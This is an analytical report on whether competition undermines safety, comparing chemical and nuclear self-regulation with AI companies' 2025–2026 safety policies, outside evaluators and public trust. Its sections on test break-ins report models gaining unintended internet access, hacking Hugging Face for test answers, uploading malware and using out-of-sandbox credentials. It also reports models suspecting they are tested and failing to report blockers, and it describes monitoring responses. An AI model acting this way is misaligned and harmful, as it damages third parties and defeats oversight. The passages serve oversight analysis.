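In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that the chemical industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then replaced the programme's leadership and introduced outside checks and a way to discipline members. The association announced the outside checks in 2002 and launched them in 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

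The audits did not have the effect many had hoped for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the finished version of that draft, compared members' plants with others before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement.

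The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress. The programme still set no limit on how much pollution was acceptable, so a company with modest goals and well-kept records could pass. The original codes had also come to require less beyond what the law already did. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's required activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002.

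King is more optimistic. He cites his own later research, which found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he published it in 2005, before most members had completed an audit. Two studies of ISO 14001, the international certificate that the chemical industry used as a model for its own, support him better. Vidovic and colleagues consider them the most systematic studies of that certificate, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. Such audits can apparently help in some settings, though it isn't clear why they didn't help here.

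According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System*, members must still pass these audits on a fixed timetable, and a national accreditation board oversees the auditing firms. This oversight makes the auditors more independent but doesn't change what they look for.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as follow stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran reactors founded an inspection body, INPO. Barnett and King quote its first chairman, who later explained the companies' reasoning: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

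INPO's system has several parts that depend on each other. The most detailed description dates from 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

Oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) starts with an inspection of every site once every two years. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and another one or two writing and reviewing its report. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team watches how people work, including how operators handle simulated emergencies, and avoids checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes. INPO pays its staff as much as the industry does, so it can hire people who understand reactors as well as the people they inspect do.

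INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president shows the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A plant that gets a 5 has to shut down, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1.

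This gets the attention of people who can spend money on a problem. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Companies also lend staff to other companies' plants with poor grades, because an accident there would hurt the lending companies too.

Nuclear companies insure their plants against damage and lost production through a mutual insurer, which they own together. The insurer can look at INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with good ones. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equally strict oversight. As of 2010, no company had tried to rely on other oversight instead of INPO membership. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left could lose its insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance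 Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a similar mutual insurer for the largest AI developers.

The last part is a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems. This mattered at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the company did too little, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then called the company's restart plan seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

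People in the industry remember Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. The case also shows the limits of peer pressure, since more than three years passed between the first reports and the change of management, and the plant closed only when the government ordered it to.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The industry's record improved a great deal. American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent of the time in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and by 2010 the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelling study that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full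 power.

It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every company with a reactor joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they could in the chemical industry. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Companies would have wanted fewer emergency shutdowns even without INPO, because even a simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive who spoke to Camacho.

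The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but this is limited evidence that the industry's self-policing worked. About 100 reactors have run for more than 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years in total. If each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be a 40 percent chance of seeing none in that time. Smaller problems are a better guide because they happen more often, and they did decline.

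Much of the praise for INPO comes from its own executives and members, and its grades are secret, so outsiders can't check them. Even so, events like those at Peach Bottom suggest that it changed how some plants were run. It probably made reactors safer, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### Why safer reactors did not bring new orders

Regulators can only approve nuclear plants that someone wants to build, so a lack of approvals could reflect weak demand rather than public distrust. Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that regulators had approved no new American plants since Three Mile Island, and blamed the deep public concern that the accident caused. But if lost trust had been the industry's main problem, a better safety record should eventually have brought customers back.

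The Three Mile Island accident can't explain all of the decline in reactor orders, which began before it. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a few a year after 1974, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and reactors had become more expensive to build. The accident deepened the decline by adding public opposition and new safety requirements.

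Better operation may have reduced the need for new plants. A reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 50 percent more electricity than one that runs 60 percent of the time, so INPO's members gained a lot from their existing reactors without new orders. When the NRC finally approved two new reactors in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, their owners finished them years late and far over budget, which more public trust would not have prevented.

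INPO also couldn't protect its members from the effects of accidents elsewhere. According to Camacho, the Fukushima accident halted the nuclear revival that many people in the industry had expected in the United States. Self-regulation reduces the risk that a member will cause the next disaster, but the public may not care whether the company responsible was a member.

### The start-ups that have not joined

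That problem has now reached the United States, where dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine of them belong to a government pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. In April only one of the nine, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, told Camacho it hoped to join that year. Three said they might join, and the other four did not answer.

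Some of this reluctance may be temporary. Most of the new companies have only designs on paper, and INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. INPO already had 11 companies in its supplier programme, including several newcomers, and was talking to a dozen more.

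But the start-ups also have different incentives. A company that already owns reactors could lose billions if someone else's accident, including a start-up's, turned the public against nuclear power. A start-up with no reactor has much less to lose and may need to show investors quick progress. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen how INPO improves reliability, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape.

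Meanwhile, the government plans to inspect less. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture and said INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. The two bodies work closely together and jointly wrote the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But INPO's strength has always depended partly on the NRC's power to close a plant. If the NRC relies on INPO while new companies stay out of INPO, both kinds of oversight could weaken.

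### What separates the two industries

Responsible Care and INPO both grew out of a disaster that damaged a whole industry, but they differed in almost every other way.

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms | Every company that runs a reactor |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Permanent inspectors and staff from other companies |
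| What they check | Whether the company follows the listed practices | How the plant runs in practice |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | All the chief executives, and the insurer |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of association membership | Possible loss of insurance |
| Government's part | None in enforcing the codes | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited |

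Two industries are too few to show for certain which of these features mattered most. The chemical industry's later experience suggests that outside checks aren't enough if they cover procedures instead of results. In an article for the Tuck School of Business that draws on research in several industries, King puts penalties for breaking the rules first, and adds impartial checks and a forum where members can change the rules as conditions change. Because competition law makes it hard for companies to punish each other, effective programmes usually rely on a government or outside groups to impose penalties.

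Self-regulation can also fail when the government doesn't enforce it, as happened in American banking. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman declared the scheme a failure and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

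The other failure involved coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. Instead of regulating it, the government left electricity companies to follow a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants overseen by INPO and the NRC. The same company could therefore be closely supervised in one business and hardly at all in another.

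Limited competition may be the hardest feature of INPO to copy. When INPO began, most electricity companies were regional monopolies whose prices the state controlled. A company that warned the others about a faulty valve, or closed a reactor for a month to fix one, did not lose its customers to them. King and Lenox list this among the reasons INPO succeeded, along with the small number of companies and the regulator in the background. The leading AI companies are also few, but one that delays a release for a month can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

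## How AI companies have responded to rivals' releases and failures

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it got ahead of Google and Meta, which had been developing similar systems that many observers thought were at least as good. According to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published in January 2023, both companies had held back because they feared causing offence or being sued. Large companies had been nervous since 2016, when users easily prompted Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist statements. OpenAI was much smaller and had less to lose. After ChatGPT's success, Google reportedly declared a "code red" to release AI products faster.

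Meta released a demo of Galactica, an AI model for scientific research, in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because scholars complained that it produced false information. ChatGPT also produced false information, but OpenAI kept it online and became the best-known company in the field. Google hurried to compete with its own chatbot, Bard. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

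It is debatable whether OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT, but the company did profit from a product with known flaws, as step 1 assumes. Google's reaction fits only the part of step 4 about a rival's head start, because Google hurried in response to ChatGPT's success, not a shared bad reputation. Companies can also release products faster without testing them less. Axios predicted that the large companies' restraint could erode, but did not measure whether it had.

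### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions OpenAI set itself, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

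Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 50 would add little risk, though it could not go below 40. Companies with such a rule therefore can't keep undercutting each other, but they can all lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company, which may have made no promises.

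The clause drew criticism at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's 2026 announcements about its strongest models describe stricter safeguards, so the clause matters mainly as a sign of what the company thinks it might have to do.

Other changes in April 2025 also suggested less caution. OpenAI removed the risk of AI manipulating people's opinions from the framework and left it to its usage rules for customers. The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its main 2023 model. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. Step 4 predicts shorter reviews, but automating part of the work, as OpenAI said it was doing, can also shorten them.

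### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a stronger promise than anything in OpenAI's framework. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral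 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's statement describes step 4, except that Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, like a firm in Askell and colleagues' game that thinks its rival is unlikely to be careful.

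Anthropic may also have dropped its promise to pause for a less flattering reason, which is that keeping it was about to lose the company money. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold in automating AI research. Past that threshold, its policy required a detailed case that it had limited the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. The company replaced the policy two weeks later. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the danger is remote, but acting on it means stopping work. Competition would increase the resulting loss, but even a company without rivals would lose money.

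Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe |
| All its closest competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
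| Competitors are close behind and careless | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. They resemble a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing game, in which a player starts safe and then copies its rival. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its competitors to copy them.

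Some of the policy's other changes made it stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports and submit those on its most capable models to outside reviewers. In April, a trust independent of the company's management gained the power to demand such a review, and it must approve the reviewers. But the company calls its new safety goals "not hard commitments", and in July it cut the number of employees who must be shown the complete risk reports from all regular staff to 200.

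Anthropic's broken promise may do more damage than the lack of a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, describes outsiders who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If competitors ask the same question, each has less reason to expect the others to be careful.

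### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's case was the first to become public. In July its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking skill. They gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't meant them to have and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped it.

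OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. If so, the company had protected its products better than its own research, which neither customers nor regulators were watching.

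Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and had reported four incidents by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public collection that programmers download from.

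In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. Meta attributed the incident to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company, according to an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

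The models in these incidents were taking tests, not serving customers, so this was not careless deployment in the strict sense. But the incidents show what a company can save by being careless in research. OpenAI now monitors all such tests of its stronger models, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work on the same chips, which is a real advantage in a race and the kind that step 1 describes.

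Similar accidents at four companies in one summer suggest a common cause. One possible cause is competition. Another is that models had become better at hacking than their testers expected, which is how Pachocki explained OpenAI's case. This second explanation would be an example of the unintended carelessness that Askell and colleagues described.

### What OpenAI changed, and how much it paused

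OpenAI immediately announced that it was tightening its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). It suspended many experiments until it could isolate them better. Its new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

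By November OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and customer release.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, according to its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller ones continued. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to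 normal". News reports such as Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, made it sound as if all training had stopped.

These details come from OpenAI, which has a reason to exaggerate its caution. But it also has a reason to hide delays from investors and competitors, so the account is believable.

The breach was only one of the causes. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. A written policy therefore seems to have slowed the company down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release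 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger.

Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down alone for a few weeks, with no guarantee that its competitors would follow. That counts against the strictest version of step 4, in which competition always prevents a company from being more careful than its rivals.

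However, the pause doesn't show that a company could hold back for long. By mid-November OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of the model it had delayed. OpenAI had also slowed down because of its own accident and test results, so the summer offers less evidence of how companies respond to a competitor's failure. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX joined OpenAI in September in endorsing a possible pause across the industry. Endorsing a pause is easy, but companies that saw a rival's accident as permission to relax would be unlikely to do it.

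### What departing employees say

Several people who worked on safety at these companies have publicly condemned them. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

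Employees see things that companies don't publish, and the person in charge of safety reports should know how much time those reports got. Leike's complaint is also relevant to the argument about racing, because he described products taking priority over safety. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. An employee who thinks standards are improving has no reason to leave over them, and the news seldom covers people who stay. Resignations are therefore better evidence that serious problems exist than that those problems are getting worse.

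OpenAI also reorganised its safety work, which worried critics. In July 2026 it dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework, describing the change as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. A month later it announced that the framework needed rewriting. Moving specialists into other teams can spread their knowledge, but it may leave nobody whose main job is to raise objections.

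OpenAI's openness has been uneven. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasts the detailed account that Hugging Face published in July with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI later published a full technical report. The nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed at the top of its review that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

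### Newer models break fewer rules in tests

Anthropic's models seem to have improved since the summer. The company puts them in a deliberately weakened test environment and counts how often they use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded malicious software, used such passwords or files in 39 percent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 percent for a later model, Opus 5.5, and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

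A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the models may be behaving well partly because they suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that when British government testers examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a safety test. Such a model might behave differently in real use, much as the carmakers' small SUVs gave the best protection on the side that had a published crash test.

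OpenAI's results are more mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than the previous Astra. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Both companies tested their own models and published some unwelcome results.

### Outside evaluators and the copying of a higher standard

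The clearest case of a company copying a competitor's higher standard began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it.

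Anthropic began first. In October it gave six METR employees desks, company computers and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can remove certain sensitive details from METR's reports but can't veto their publication.

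OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the four organisations listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study how AI models behave or work internally.

| Evaluator | Company | Team or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | The company's overall risks |
| METR | OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning |
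| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

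The terms are still better than June's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential.

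This partly supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. Altman matched Anthropic's promise within a day, although OpenAI then delivered less than Anthropic had. Other pressures complicate the example. Both companies had just had embarrassing accidents, and at the end of September they signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as a way of keeping that pledge and didn't mention Altman's promise. Anthropic's example probably explains the promise better than it explains what OpenAI eventually did.

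Competition can also limit openness. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside Anthropic, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this sort of secrecy makes it harder for competitors to hold back.

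Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to friendships between METR and Anthropic employees and to an office building METR shares with staff from AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. INPO's inspectors are also close to their industry, but a regulator backs them, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

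### Why competition is hard to blame or clear

The study of New York's emissions tests could compare garages that had many competitors with garages that had none. Every frontier AI company has competitors, so there is no such comparison group. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because the technology has changed too, and a company can add safeguards every year while the risks grow faster. OpenAI had far stricter safeguards in November 2026 than when it released ChatGPT, but it also had a model that could find unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

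AI companies also face pressure from investors. In September Anthropic was expected to seek about $100 billion in a stock market listing, and OpenAI was considering its own. Even without competitors, a company planning a listing would want to show future shareholders new products.

A company that blames its rivals has something to gain. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise makes the decision look forced and supports the company's case for rules that would bind everyone. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Anthropic has been fairly consistent, since it also took a burdensome step alone when it gave METR access. Even so, only the company knows whether it would have kept its promise if it had faced less competition.

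Incident counts can be misleading because a company that looks for problems finds more of them. Suppose two companies each have 100 security incidents a year. One monitors all its research, catches 80 and reports them. The other monitors a quarter of its research and catches 20. The careful company appears four times as dangerous. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by the autumn. They probably found some of these because they had added monitoring since July. If newspapers and customers punish companies for high counts, a company that wants to look safe has a reason to monitor less and disclose less.

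A better test would resemble Hill and Stein's study of protein structures. AI companies would have to publish how many days they tested each model and which tests they skipped. Researchers could then compare models released close to a rival's launch with models that were not. The first group would include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about a week later.

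## Public trust in AI and the use of AI

Americans became more worried about AI after 2022, but they also used it more every year. If distrust kept people away from AI, as step 3 assumes, its use should have slowed. Americans have been less willing to give AI projects public permission, and in November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every place that held a vote on them.

### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

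Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The last column of the table comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

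| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | No figure |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. Concern has since varied by no more than two points, which could be due to chance, while the share of people using ChatGPT has more than doubled. Pew reworded the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last increase in use is approximate.

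Average concern about AI has stayed flat, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 percent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Concern grew most among adults under 30, who are also the heaviest users of chatbots. Two thirds of them use one, compared with 23 percent of people aged 65 and over.

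Someone can trust a chatbot's answers and still worry that it will take their job, so concern about AI is different from distrust. Pew came closer to measuring trust when it asked whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that they would. Over that period, the share rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans. Supporters of both parties can buy the same products, so careless releases are unlikely to explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. The change of president in 2025 is a more likely explanation.

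Attitudes toward AI in Gallup's yearly poll with Bentley University improved for two years and then worsened, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In the latest round, nearly 40 percent of adults believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and only 27 percent trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Gallup asks about harm and Pew about feelings, which may be why Gallup's results changed and Pew's did not.

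The broadest international evidence comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. 66 percent used AI regularly and 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, trust had fallen while adoption had risen, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

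### Use and revenue kept growing

About a third of American adults had used a chatbot by the summer of 2024. By February 2026, about half used one, and a quarter did so every day. Polls that ask about AI in general find more users. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

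OpenAI's revenue grew faster still. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Part of that money comes from businesses, so it is weaker evidence about the general public than the surveys are.

These figures contradict the strong form of step 3, in which careless releases stop people from adopting AI. Chinese parents abandoned domestic milk powder within months of the melamine scandal, but Americans have not abandoned chatbots in a similar way. Distrust could still have slowed adoption.

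### People who use AI without trusting it

One defence of step 3 is that use is a poor sign of trust, and the evidence supports this. Morga (2026) reports in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* that about one in five Americans who had looked for financial advice in the past year turned to AI. Yet only 3 percent of all adults had a great deal of confidence in its expertise on money. Many more people used free internet research than a professional adviser, although they trusted advisers more. Cost and convenience seem to affect what people use at least as much as trust does.

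That helps explain why AI companies have kept growing, but it weakens the argument that they need public trust to sell their products. It may even be good for safety. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, developers stay careful because enough users keep checking. Someone who asks a chatbot about pensions and then looks up the answer elsewhere is doing this kind of checking. If a failure only teaches people to check, a careful company may lose little from it.

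Some people may also use AI they dislike because their employers require it, but this can explain only part of the growth in use. In Pew's February survey, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for work. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, but daily personal use, which employers don't require, rose almost as much, from 14 to 21 percent.

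Some AI use is hardly a choice, though. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60 percent of adults read them. A company can add AI to an already popular product without first persuading anyone to trust AI, so distrust may do more to slow a start-up that sells only a chatbot.

### How much faster adoption might have been

The other half of American adults don't use chatbots, and some of them might if they trusted AI more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked these non-users about five possible reasons.

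| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Worried about how companies will use their personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
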